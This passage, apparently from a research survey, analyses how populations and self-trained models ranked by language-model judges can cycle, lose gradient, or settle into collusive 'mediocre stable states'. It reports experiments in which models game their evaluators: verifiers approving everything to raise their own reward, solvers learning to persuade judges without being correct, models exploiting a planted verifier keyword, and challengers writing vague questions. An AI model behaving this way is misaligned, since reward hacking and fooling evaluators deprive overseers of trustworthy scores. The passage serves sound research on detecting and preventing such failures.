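Within each round, the search used MAP-Elites to sort warriors into cells by how many parallel threads they launched and how much memory they touched. When Kumar and colleagues put all warriors into a single cell, so that only the best one survived, fitness within rounds was lower, especially in later rounds. Keeping different types therefore helped the search find strong warriors, but the ablation didn't measure whether diversity also reduces cycling.

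All these cycles arose without judging errors, because the simulator applied the rules of the game correctly. A population ranked by a language model could also cycle even without judging errors, if the prompts really have different strengths. The judge's inconsistencies would be an additional cause.

### Halls of fame and leagues

Testing new variants against old champions is a long-established remedy. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed the *hall of fame*, an archive of the best variant from every generation. Later variants must play against a sample from this archive as well as against current rivals.

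The three prompts show why this helps. Suppose that in generation 22, when B has 74% of the population, rewording produces a prompt D that beats A, B and C 60% of the time each. D's fitness is 0.60, but A's is 0.63 because A usually beats B. Selection that keeps only the top scorer would choose A and discard D, the better prompt. Against a hall of fame containing one copy each of A, B and C, A scores 0.50 and D scores 0.60. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) describes the same problem in coevolution generally, where a strong strategy can look weak if it is tested at an unfavourable point in the cycle.

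The main drawback of playing against past champions is the extra evaluations. If 20 variants play only the latest champion for 25 generations, there are 500 matches. If they play every champion so far, there are 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 6,500. With ten letters per match and two orders per letter, that is 130,000 calls to the judge instead of 10,000. Sampling five old champions per generation keeps the number of matches below 2,500, but a sample may miss an opponent that would have exposed a weakness.

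Old champions can also stop being informative, because an opponent that everyone beats no longer helps to rank anyone. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect on a leaderboard by using each of 22 models in turn as the common opponent. The strongest, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 tasks, so those tasks couldn't help rank the others. Very weak opponents were also poor choices, and medium-strength ones gave rankings closest to those from a full round robin. The study didn't involve evolution, but a hall of fame fills up with weak opponents as a population improves.

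AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top level of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a more elaborate method called league training. The league kept frozen copies of earlier agents, and the main agents played more often against those that still beat them, so fewer matches went to opponents that no longer posed a challenge. The league also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Exploiters can expose flaws that no past champion would reveal, but training them takes a lot of extra computing.

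An alternative that takes less computation is to keep one old opponent as a fixed reference. Shi and colleagues score each variant partly against this reference and partly against current opponents, and replace the reference only when a new variant is clearly good enough to replace it. They tested the method on rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play all three moves equally often. Ordinary evolution strategies moved away from the equal mix, ending at a KL divergence of 0.088, while the version with a reference came within 0.0005. In a game with 1,000 moves the difference was small, with a divergence of 0.0114 without the reference and 0.0108 with it.

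None of these methods protects against judge exploitation. A prompt that fools the judge in a new way will also beat the old champions, and may look like the first real improvement in many generations.

### What would show that a judge-ranked population is cycling

Because a population may never contain the variants that form a loop in a judge's preferences, a convincing demonstration would need saved variants from many generations and three findings about them:

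- An early variant loses to a later one, which loses to a still later one, which loses to the early one. Each result has to hold up over many letters and in both orders. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, so 70% is clearly different from 50% but 55% is not.
- The population returns to the early type. This should be judged by how the replies behave, since two prompts with different wording can produce the same replies.
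- Selection causes the return. If experimenters start new populations with A, B or C in the majority, the type that beats the majority should grow each time, and it should not do so when survivors are chosen at random.

Counting loops after the run can easily mislead. Champions from 25 generations form 2,300 triples, and if all the champions were equally good and each pair were compared only once, about 575 of those triples would be loops by chance. The count has to be compared with the number that a single ranking plus noise would produce, as in the test by Chawla and colleagues.

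The evidence above doesn't meet this standard. The studies of judges compare fixed sets of answers, not evolving ones, and Kumar and colleagues observed cycles in evolving programs that were scored by a simulator, not a language model. Together they make cycling under a language-model judge plausible, especially among closely matched variants, but they don't establish that it happens or how much progress would be lost if it did.

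## Loss of gradient: when the evaluator can no longer tell variants apart

In a cycling population, some variants still score higher than others, even though selecting them brings no overall progress. Selection can also fail because every variant gets the same score, which is called loss of gradient, or disengagement. This would happen if the company's test letters were so simple that all 20 prompts answered them perfectly, or so complicated that every prompt failed. Choosing parents by score would then be no better than choosing them at random.

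The prompts keep changing even after they all get the same score. Rewording sometimes damages a prompt, for example by dropping the instruction to look up the refund deadline, and selection normally removes the damaged copies because they score lower. When every prompt fails, a damaged prompt can't score any lower, so nothing stops the damage from building up. When every prompt passes, selection still removes a prompt that becomes bad enough to fail an easy letter, but any skill that the easy letters don't need can disappear unnoticed.

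### The numbers game

Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack built a simple model of this in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001). Each member of a population is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and its value is the number of ones. Higher values are better, so the experimenter can always see a member's true quality, but the algorithm scores it only by the share of contests it wins against members of a second population. The member with the higher value wins each contest. Ordinary evolution, which uses the value itself as fitness, solves this task easily.

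In the example below, one population represents the variants and the other the tests, as in Hillis's experiment with sorting networks. Each population has three numbers, and each number is matched against all three in the other population.

| Stage | Variants | Their fitness | Tests | Their fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40, 42, 45 | 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 41, 43, 46 | ⅓, ⅔, 1 |
| Later | 44, 46, 47 | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 52, 55 | 1, 1, 1 |

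Early on, variants and tests with higher numbers earn higher fitness, so both populations improve. If the tests improve a little faster, every test eventually beats every variant. The variant with 47 ones is still better than the one with 44, but both score 0, and the tests all score 1.

From then on only mutation changes the averages. In the version used by Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, each bit has a small probability m of mutating, and a mutated bit becomes a one with probability b. A string with n ones therefore changes in one generation by an average of

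m(100b − n)

With m = 0.03 and b = 0.5, a population that averages 90 ones loses 1.2 of them in the first generation, because nine in ten of the mutated bits were already ones. The average falls halfway to 50 in about 23 generations, and after 50 generations it is about 59.

In *Substitution of the Fittest*, Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021) show such a run. They set b at 0.75 for the tests and 0.25 for the variants to imitate the common situation where hard tests are easier to find than good solutions. Both populations reached about 50 ones by generation 150. Then the tests pulled ahead, and the variants drifted down to 25 ones while the tests drifted up to 75. By then the two populations were too far apart for chance alone to bring them back together.

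The tests in that run improved without any selection, so drift isn't always harmful. It moves a population towards whatever the copying process tends to produce, which for prompts depends on the model that rewords them. In the neutral condition of the market experiment, for example, accuracy rose even though agents survived by chance. If a population of very accurate prompts lost its gradient, its accuracy might therefore fall back towards the rewording model's default level, which may be well above zero.

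### Fifteen opponents or one

Disengagement also depends on how many opponents each individual plays. Noble's lecture on Watson and Pollack's experiment, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describes two populations of 25 numbers. Both populations rose to the maximum when each number played 15 opponents, but they disengaged from time to time when each played only one.

A calculation suggests why. Suppose the tests have become so hard that only two of the 25 can still separate good variants from bad. A variant that faces 15 different tests, drawn at random, has an 85% chance of facing at least one of those two. With only one test per variant, the chance falls to 8%, so only about two variants in a population of 25 face a test that reveals anything about them.

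Cartlidge distinguishes this from full disengagement, in which no test in the population could separate the variants, so a larger sample wouldn't help. Larger samples and larger populations made disengagement rarer in the experiments but never eliminated it. The same arithmetic applies to prompts. If only two letters in 25 are hard enough to separate the prompts, and each prompt is scored on one or two letters, most of the judge's scores won't help tell the prompts apart.

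### Tests that earn more by losing sometimes

In ordinary coevolution, the fittest tests are those that defeat every variant, even though they can't be used to tell which variant is better. Tests that only some variants pass can be used for this, but they leave fewer offspring. Selection therefore removes the useful tests just when they are becoming rare.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, changed the reward. Their idea came from parasites, which can lose out by harming their hosts so much that the hosts die before passing them on. Biologists call the degree of harm virulence. With *reduced virulence*, a test's fitness is

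f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where x is the share of contests the test wins, divided by the share won by the best test of that generation, and v is the virulence, set between 0.5 and 1. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − x/v)², which makes its shape easier to see. Fitness peaks at 1 when x equals v and falls away on both sides.

| Virulence | x = 0 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
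| v = 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| v = 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| v = 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

At v = 1 the curve rises over its whole range, so the tests keep the ranking that ordinary coevolution would give them. At v = 0.75 the best test gets no more fitness than one that wins half as often. At v = 0.5 its fitness is zero, the same as that of a test that never wins. Because x is relative to the best test, the win rate at the peak depends on how often the best test wins. If the best test defeats 60% of the variants it meets, v = 0.5 gives the highest fitness to a test that defeats 30%.

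Cartlidge and Bullock tried this on the numbers game with populations of 25 and five opponents per contestant, and gave the tests a mutation advantage (b = 0.75 against 0.5). In a typical run at v = 1, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random numbers but lowered v to 0.75 at generation 250, the second disengagement didn't happen. With v at 0.75 from the start, neither disengagement happened.

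Cartlidge raised the tests' advantage to b = 0.9, and at v = 1 the populations separated within 50 generations and stayed apart. Starting at v = 0.75 prevented this, but lowering v after they had separated had no effect, because once every test wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all receive the same fitness whatever the value of v.

### What gentler tests cost

Reduced virulence also weakens the pressure to improve. To measure this effect without the risk of disengagement, Cartlidge had the members of a single population play one another. After 600 generations, the population averaged 99.1 ones at v = 1, 94.8 at v = 0.75 and 75.1 at v = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest one that prevents disengagement, and it may change during a run.

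Cartlidge also tried adjusting v automatically. With five opponents and half a point for a draw, a contestant can get 11 different scores. If C scores are possible and c of them occur in the population, (c − 1)/(C − 1) roughly measures how well the tests separate the variants. For example, it is 0.7 if 8 of the 11 scores occur. Two rules that lowered v whenever this measure fell averaged 99.2 and 99.0 in the single-population game, so they barely reduced performance when there was no danger of losing the gradient.

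The benefit carried over to a harder problem, sorting 13 numbers with 45 comparisons. Over 30 runs per condition, v = 0.75 and v = 0.5 produced significantly better networks than v = 1, especially in small populations. When opponents came from anywhere in the population, ordinary coevolution did no better than fresh random tests until the population reached 100. Random tests are a useful baseline for any method of evolving tests. In the numbers game, they kept the variants at around 60 ones, compared with about 90 for a well-matched opposing population and about 50 for drift alone. Most random tests are too easy or too hard, but a few usually fall in the useful range.

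Later methods need less tuning. Substitution of the fittest, proposed by Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, compares the two populations' average scores. When the gap widens, it replaces some of the leading population's best members with its worst, and some of the trailing population's worst members with its best. They compared it with a method that adjusts v automatically, but only on the numbers game, with 50 runs for each of 50 combinations of mutation bias. Substitution kept the populations engaged in every run for 38 of the combinations, and the older method did so for 12. Yet the two reached the maximum about equally often. Substitution reached it in at least 40 of the 50 runs for 20 combinations, and the older method did so for 21. Staying engaged is evidently necessary for progress but doesn't guarantee it. The older method was also at a disadvantage, since its settings had been tuned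 for shorter runs and a narrower range of biases.

### Questions that divide a model's answers

Researchers who train language models on their own questions use a very similar reward. In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, a "challenger" model writes questions and a "solver" model answers each of them several times. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out, the challenger's reward for a question is

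1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. If all ten answers agree, the question is worth 0. If seven agree, it is worth 0.6, and if five agree, it is worth the maximum of 1. If the most common answer appears only twice, as may happen with a question far beyond the solver's ability, the value drops to 0.4.

The peak is at one half because the solver learns by comparing its own answers to the same question, and it has nothing to learn from if they all earn the same reward. When answers are either right or wrong, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer, and this is also largest at one half. The reduced virulence curve at v = 0.5 is 4x(1 − x), which is four times this variance when the best test wins all its contests. So researchers in the two fields arrived at nearly the same rule, that a good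 test is one whose outcome is hard to predict.

R-Zero has no answer key and treats the most common answer as correct. Its reward therefore measures disagreement, which a question can cause without being difficult. Suppose the challenger asks for the last day to return a parcel that arrived on 1 May, given 14 days to do so. The answer is 14 May if 1 May counts as the first day, and 15 May if the count starts on 2 May. If the solver's answers split evenly between the two, the question earns the full reward, even though they differ only because the wording is ambiguous. Asking the solver to guess a coin toss would earn the same reward if its guesses split evenly. A challenger can therefore raise its reward by writing vaguer questions instead of harder ones.

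Training on such a question teaches the solver to repeat whichever date got more votes. Agreement then rises and the question loses its value, just as they would if the solver had learned the correct answer. If the solver instead gives the same wrong answer every time, p is 1 and the question has no value, so the challenger has no incentive to ask about the solver's most confident errors.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* similarly criticises the reward for capturing only how confused the solver is. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a second term that rewards disagreement between several versions of the solver. This could favour questions on which the versions have learned different things, but it doesn't obviously exclude the question about the parcel, since each version might settle on a different way of counting.

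Majority voting also limits the gains this kind of training can guarantee. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) leave the question writer untrained and have it rewrite its questions, usually keeping a new version if it divides the solver's answers more evenly. On three models, this gave results competitive with R-Zero's in 52 to 61% less time. They also prove, for an idealised version, that the solver's single answers become about as accurate as its majority vote was at the start. The proof doesn't show that the trained solver can produce answers the original model couldn't.

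### J-Zero and the judge's ceiling

Open-ended tasks have no majority answer to count, so a judge has to score the replies. How well the judge tells them apart may limit how far the model that writes them can improve. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by training a system once with a frozen judge and once with a judge that kept learning. It used reinforcement learning instead of evolution, but both methods depend on differences in score.

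The challenger and solver both start from the same base model, Qwen3 with four or eight billion parameters. The judge is an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Each iteration has four stages:

1. The challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver's replies get low scores, with penalties for repetition and bad formatting.
2. The solver answers a large pool of new tasks several times each, and the system keeps the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation.
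3. The solver trains on those tasks for 15 steps to raise its scores.
4. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of replies in which one is presumed to be better.

The challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, so the challenger gains most from tasks the solver fails completely, much like a test at v = 1. The second stage compensates by discarding tasks on which all replies score alike.

The way the replies in a pair were produced determines which counts as better, because using the judge's own choices would reinforce its existing biases. In one type of pair, the solver's reply counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer. In the other type, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined reply counts as better than the solver's ordinary one, so the judge gets examples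 that are supposed to be above the solver's current level.

The table gives average benchmark scores for the four-billion-parameter model. Checkable tasks include mathematics, general reasoning and following exact instructions. Open-ended tasks include creative writing and general requests.

| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
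| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, learning judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With the learning judge, both averages rose through all ten iterations. The frozen-judge version kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off. R-Zero peaked after two. The larger model improved by similar amounts with the learning judge, from 50.7 to 58.6 on checkable tasks and from 13.2 to 23.4 on open-ended ones.

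Most of the improvement was achieved with a frozen judge, which accounts for 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. The larger shortfall on open-ended tasks is consistent with a frozen judge reaching a ceiling, since quality there depends on finer distinctions. But language models grade those benchmarks, so some of the extra gain from training the judge could come from preferences it shares with the graders. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop each run, which makes the final figures slightly optimistic.

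The training pairs were less reliable than their design suggests. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two replies in each pair and at first agreed with the presumed order in 87.9% of the solver–challenger pairs, but agreement fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. For the pairs with combined replies, agreement was 21.1% in the first iteration and stayed below 50% through the third, so until then training on these pairs mostly pushed the judge toward the wrong preference. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70 to 80%.

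The two versions of J-Zero, one with a frozen judge and one with a learning judge, also began to diverge after the third iteration. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the solver reaching the frozen judge's ceiling. Part of the gap may instead have opened because the learning judge was by then receiving mostly correct examples, although that wouldn't explain why the frozen-judge version levelled off. Levelling off on outside benchmarks also doesn't prove that the frozen judge could no longer tell the replies apart, because the same curve would appear if the solver had found ways to keep raising its scores from the judge without writing better replies.

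A judge that learns can also lose its standards entirely, so unfreezing it isn't a safe default.

### Solved, saturated or exploited

When scores stop being informative, the designer needs to know why, because each cause has a different remedy. If the task is solved, the search can end. If the judge is saturated, it needs replacing with a more discerning one, and if the variants are exploiting a bias in the judge, that bias needs correcting. The judge's scores alone rarely show which cause applies, but comparing them with grades from people or an unrelated judge on a sample of the same variants can.

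| Situation | The judge's scores | Independent grades |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | Bunched near the top | Also bunched near the top |
| Tests too hard | Bunched near the bottom | Still spread out |
| Judge saturated | Bunched, with differences that don't repeat | Still spread out, but unrelated to the scores |
| Judge exploited | Spread out and rising, with differences that repeat | Flat or falling as the scores rise |

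Cartlidge calls the state of a solved task asymmetrical disengagement. Once every sorting network sorts every list, the lists all score zero and drift, while a network that gets worse still loses fitness. This protection may not last, because the drifting lists tend to become easier, and faulty networks can then survive. Designers who want to preserve the solution should therefore store the hardest tests instead of letting them keep evolving.

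Saturation is harder to spot with a language-model judge than in the numbers game, because noise keeps the scores from being identical. Twenty equally good prompts might score anywhere from 0.86 to 0.94, and selection would still breed from the top half. In the breeder's equation, the selection differential S would be large, but heritability, and therefore the response R, would be close to zero. Counting the distinct scores, as Cartlidge did, would wrongly suggest that the judge could still tell the prompts apart.

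Scoring every prompt twice, on fresh replies to the same letters, shows whether the evaluator can tell the prompts apart. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of the variance reflects lasting differences between the prompts. If the correlation is near zero, the differences are noise. This check matters more when a training method divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation, as the evolution strategies of Qiu and colleagues and the reinforcement learning in J-Zero both do. Score differences of a thousandth of a point between copies then change the weights about as much as differences of a tenth would, even if the smaller differences are due to chance.

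Exploitation passes the marking test, since a trick that fools the judge once will usually fool it again. It can also end up looking like saturation, because once every prompt has inherited the trick, the scores bunch at the top and no longer separate the prompts. Comparing late prompts with saved ones from early generations can then distinguish the two cases. Independent graders will agree that the late prompts are better if the judge is merely saturated, but will find little of the improvement shown in its scores if it has been fooled.

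Zhao and colleagues report near-maximum BigGen scores, but these scores come from the same judge that guided the search. They are therefore equally consistent with a solved task, a saturated judge that can no longer tell variants apart, and a judge whose flaws the search has exploited.

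## Collapse when the judge learns alongside the models

Training the judge during the run can stop it from saturating, as in J-Zero, but it also gives the judge its own reward. The judge and the variants can then settle into behaviour that earns both high scores while the variants' work stays poor.

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, call this a *mediocre stable state*. They describe learning as a game between a teacher, who sets questions, and a student, who answers them. Each adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff, and an outside measure shows how good the student really is. In a mediocre stable state, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing alone, and the student no longer improves on the outside measure. Their example from ordinary schools is a student who gets every answer right and rewards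 the teacher with a good evaluation for not asking anything harder.

### How both sides get stuck

Suppose the company evolves its judges' instructions along with its prompts. A prompt's fitness is the share of its replies that pass. A judge's fitness is how often it gives the same verdict when it marks a reply twice. Each prompt produces either polite stock replies or full replies that state the refund deadline, and each judge checks for either politeness or the deadline. Each cell gives the prompt's fitness, then the judge's.

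| | Judge checks politeness | Judge checks the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Stock replies | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| Full replies | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.95 |

If the population starts with stock replies and politeness checks, it stays there. A prompt that switches to full replies sees its fitness drop from 0.90 to 0.70. A judge that switches to checking deadlines drops from 0.95 to 0.70, because it has to guess whether a missing deadline matters. Full replies with deadline checks are just as stable and serve customers much better, but the fitness values are the same in both states, so the company can't tell from them which one it has reached.

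In a mediocre stable state, a better prompt scores lower than the others, so selection removes it. In a cycling population, by contrast, it may win for a while before another type displaces it. After a loss of gradient, it scores the same as the others and survives only by luck.

*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) uses the term differently, for a cycle in which populations adopt the same few solutions over and over. Pollack and Blair's meaning distinguishes the two failures, which matters because an archive of old opponents can break a cycle but won't help if the judges never check deadlines.

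One failure can also cause another. If every judge passes every reply, the judges may be in equilibrium, but the prompts have lost their gradient because they all get the same score, so selection can't favor the better ones.

Pollack and Blair call some of these outcomes collusion, but neither side has to intend it. *PROVE* (2026) shows this for language-model agents that accept or reject work. An agent without evidence can expect a reward of 10p for accepting and 10(1 − p) for rejecting, where p is the probability that accepting is the right verdict. If p is 0.8, an agent that accepts everything averages 8 points, compared with 2 for one that rejects everything. Penalising the harm done by bad work can make rejecting the better choice, but the penalty needed depends on p, which the designer may not know.

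### Why backgammon may escape

Pollack and Blair developed the idea to explain their success in training a network to play backgammon. The network's 3,980 weights all started at zero. In each generation, a slightly altered copy played the current champion, and if the copy won enough games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program.

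Pollack and Blair suggest that some features of backgammon prevent mediocre stable states. Two self-taught chess players could settle for draws or keep playing the same kind of game, but backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep pushing play into unfamiliar positions. When the champion played itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85% until the opposing pieces had passed each other, so an early blunder rarely decided the result. Pollack and Blair didn't test this explanation by running the same method on a game without these features.

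Tesauro, in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that the network played substantially worse than the ones he had trained in 1992. He suggested that this was because the simple search had found only a linear approximation to good play. A learner can therefore stop improving because of its search method, even if it has not reached an equilibrium with its teacher.

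### Middling scores and empty programs

Recent experiments train a *solver*, which writes answers, together with a *verifier*, which judges them. The experiments below use gradient training rather than evolving a population, and a single language model usually plays both roles.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a four-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to score them. As the solver, the model earned 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. As the verifier, it saw two programs for the same problem and gave each a score v between 0 and 1. The tests determined whether each program was correct (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). An obvious reward for the verifier is 1 − |v − y|, which rises as v approaches y. With this reward, the verifier learned to give every program a score of about 0.5, so its scores didn't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

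Singh and colleagues explain that a middling score avoids the risk of being very wrong. But it doesn't increase the average reward. If a program is correct with probability p, a score of v earns pv + (1 − p)(1 − v) on average. When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for every v, and when p has any other value, one of the extreme scores, 0 or 1, earns more. A middling score is attractive because 0.5 always earns 0.5, whereas a score of 0 or 1 earns either 1 or nothing.

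The fix was to reward the verifier only when its score was within 0.2 of the true value. A score of 0.5 then gets no reward, but blindly guessing 1 still gets an average reward of 0.5 when half the programs are correct.

The solver could also drift towards writing empty programs. If the verifier trained on pairs in which both programs were wrong, it earned the most when they were obviously wrong, and an empty program is the easiest to reject. The solver earned nothing for writing one, so the drift presumably came through the weights it shared with the verifier. On problems where all the solver's attempts failed anyway, its own reward did not discourage empty programs. Singh and colleagues prevented this drift by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

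With both changes, joint training raised the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three coding benchmarks, compared with a model trained only as a solver.

### A verifier that rejected nearly everything

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. As in R-Zero, the model's most common answer to a problem counted as correct. The paper's baseline, built from two published methods, rewarded a verifier for accepting solutions that reached that answer and rejecting the rest.

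On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the baseline's verifier came to reject nearly every answer. The system revises whatever the verifier rejects, so it revised correct answers too. Accuracy after revision fell from about 0.45 to near zero, and first-attempt accuracy then collapsed.

If most of the labels are "wrong", rewarding a verifier for matching them favours rejecting every solution. With 70% labelled "wrong", a verifier that does this earns 0.7 without checking anything. Pan and colleagues add that solutions reaching the common answer tend to resemble each other, while the others vary widely. The verifier therefore learned the features of wrong solutions and could no longer recognise correct ones.

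CoVerRL trains the verifier on equal numbers of both labels, so rejecting everything earns only 0.5. It also trains with GRPO, while the baseline uses PPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from balancing the labels alone.

Under GRPO, the push that each set of examples gives the verifier is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the verifier accepts them. If it accepts 95% of the solutions labelled correct and 50% of those labelled wrong, the relative strengths are 0.22 and 0.50, so GRPO has the useful side effect of concentrating training on the verifier's weaker skill, rejecting wrong solutions. But the push fades as a verifier collapses, falling to 0.10 at an acceptance rate of 1% and to nothing at zero. Balanced training is therefore probably better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, much as lowering virulence in the numbers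 game had no effect once the two populations had separated.

### A verifier that approved everything

The opposite collapse occurs when approvals are the reward. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote replies, checked them against a list of requirements, and was rewarded for the share it marked as met. The model could raise this reward by writing better replies or by marking more leniently. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while its reward rose. Dash and colleagues stabilised training by adding checks with known answers, replaying earlier examples and penalising indiscriminate approval.

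Such failures don't happen in every run. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), one model both wrote and judged answers to school mathematics problems in five runs. In three of them, the share of answers that passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no such inflation. A different model then marked the answers from two of the inflated runs and one of the others. The share of wrong answers it passed rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in the inflated runs but stayed flat in the other, so the model in those two runs had learned to write answers that also persuaded a different judge.

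### Would a population collapse in the same way?

The argument about rewards also applies to selection. If judges that approve more answers reproduce more, lenient judges will spread, just as gradient training made a single verifier more lenient. Selection could even make the problem worse, because a company that ranked the five models from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* by how often the judge passed their answers would probably keep one that had learned to persuade the judge and discard the two that had not.

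The drift towards empty programs is less likely to carry over to separate populations of prompts and judges, because it seems to depend on the solver and verifier sharing weights. PopuLoRA's results also favour separating the roles, although its teachers set problems and did not grade answers. Prompts and judges that run on the same base model would still share its blind spots.

Selection also doesn't clearly favor judges that give middling scores. Suppose each judge marks 20 programs, half of them correct, and can't tell which are which. A judge that always answers 0.5 scores exactly 0.5. Judges that guess 0 or 1 at random also average 0.5, but the best of ten guessers would score about 0.67 and outrank the judge that always answers 0.5. The guesser's luck wouldn't pass to its offspring, so neither habit would have a lasting advantage over many generations.

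A judge that rejects everything would probably do less damage in a population. Selection would have no gradient to follow, so the prompts would drift, but their accuracy would not be pushed towards zero, as it was in the CoVerRL baseline.

A population can also contain several types at once, so it might escape the collapse. With the payoffs in the table, full replies beat stock replies once more than 25% of judges check deadlines, and deadline checks beat politeness checks once more than 62.5% of prompts produce full replies. A single new judge among 20 is only 5% of the judges, so selection would normally remove it. Chance could move a small population past one of these thresholds, but it could also move it back.

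Coevolving populations without language models can narrow their behaviour. Gomes and colleagues evolved 200 simulated predators against 200 prey. In 23 of 30 runs selected on fitness alone, the predators converged on the same kind of chase, although ambushes and other strategies worked about as well. These predators still hunted well. None of the experiments described here evolved a population of language-model judges, so it is unknown whether one would settle into a mediocre stable state.

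### Anchoring the judge to something outside

The usual remedy is to make the judge's reward depend partly on evidence that the system can't influence, such as labelled examples or executable tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a judge and a model that adapt to each other without such evidence can converge on shared shortcuts.

A weak anchor may not change the outcome. Suppose people label some letters, and deadline judges agree with the labels 90% of the time while politeness judges agree 50% of the time. If a share w of a judge's fitness comes from this agreement and the rest from consistency, then in a population of stock replies, the two kinds of judge score:

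- politeness: 0.95(1 − w) + 0.50w
- deadline: 0.70(1 − w) + 0.90w

Deadline judges do better only when w is above 38%. At 30%, politeness judges still lead, although their lead has shrunk from 0.25 without labels to 0.055, so selection keeps the population in the mediocre state. The threshold depends on how much judges gain from continuing to reward politeness, so no single amount of anchoring will be enough for every system.

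In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence when they trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that contained a planted error. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", models added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but they stopped improving early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", models wrote imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed to near zero. Using a correct verifier in every tenth training step rescued runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required one in every second step. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict which outcome occurred.

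The verifier was fixed, so these proportions may not apply to one that learns. Such a verifier could develop new errors between the correct steps, but it could also learn from them.

### Sci-CoE with and without labels

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring on a system that does learn. An eight-billion-parameter model answers science questions and also writes instructions for checking the answers, such as "recalculate the result backwards". A much larger, fixed model carries out the checks. In the first stage, the questions have known answers, and a check gets the highest reward if it accepts every correct solution and rejects the wrong ones. The second stage uses 18,000 questions without known answers, and a solution counts as correct if it passes at least 80% of the checks.

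The table shows percentage accuracy on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. The last row shows results with an added reward for checks that differ from one another but stay on topic.

| Training | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.62 | 63.19 | 31.76 |
| No labelled questions | 58.08 | 63.00 | 31.61 |
| 400 labelled questions | 62.12 | 63.36 | 31.79 |
| 4,000 labelled questions | 63.13 | 63.27 | 32.07 |
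| 4,000, plus reward for varied checks | 64.14 | 63.53 | 32.46 |

Training without labels made the model slightly worse on all three benchmarks, and training with labels made it slightly better. These differences are too small to be strong evidence. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the model trained without labels answered seven fewer correctly than before, and the one trained with 4,000 labels answered three more. The 400-label result also appears to come from the labelled stage alone. If so, it shows that a few hundred labels can start the process, but not that they keep the second stage stable.

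The version without labels was also partly anchored, because the large fixed model still carried out its checks. That may be why it declined slightly instead of collapsing. In another test, the trained model carried out the checks itself, and its accuracy was lower than the untrained model's on all three benchmarks (59.60% on GPQA-Diamond).

Labels used only at the start may also lose their effect. After a first stage of training on 4,000 labelled questions, a second stage that rewarded only agreement still produced many near-identical checks, some of which looked only at the answer's format. The reward for varied checks counteracted this. Including some labelled questions throughout training would probably be safer, but He and colleagues did not test that.

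### How much anchoring is enough

The number of labels only partly explains whether training collapses. V1's verifier had a test result for every program and still collapsed until Singh and colleagues changed how they rewarded it and which pairs they gave it. CoVerRL used no labels and remained stable, although its verifier still accepted about half of the wrong solutions it checked.

CoVerRL didn't need labels because the most common answer was right about 70% of the time even with voting alone. But a majority vote among judges that all prefer polite stock replies would provide no evidence about the refund deadline.

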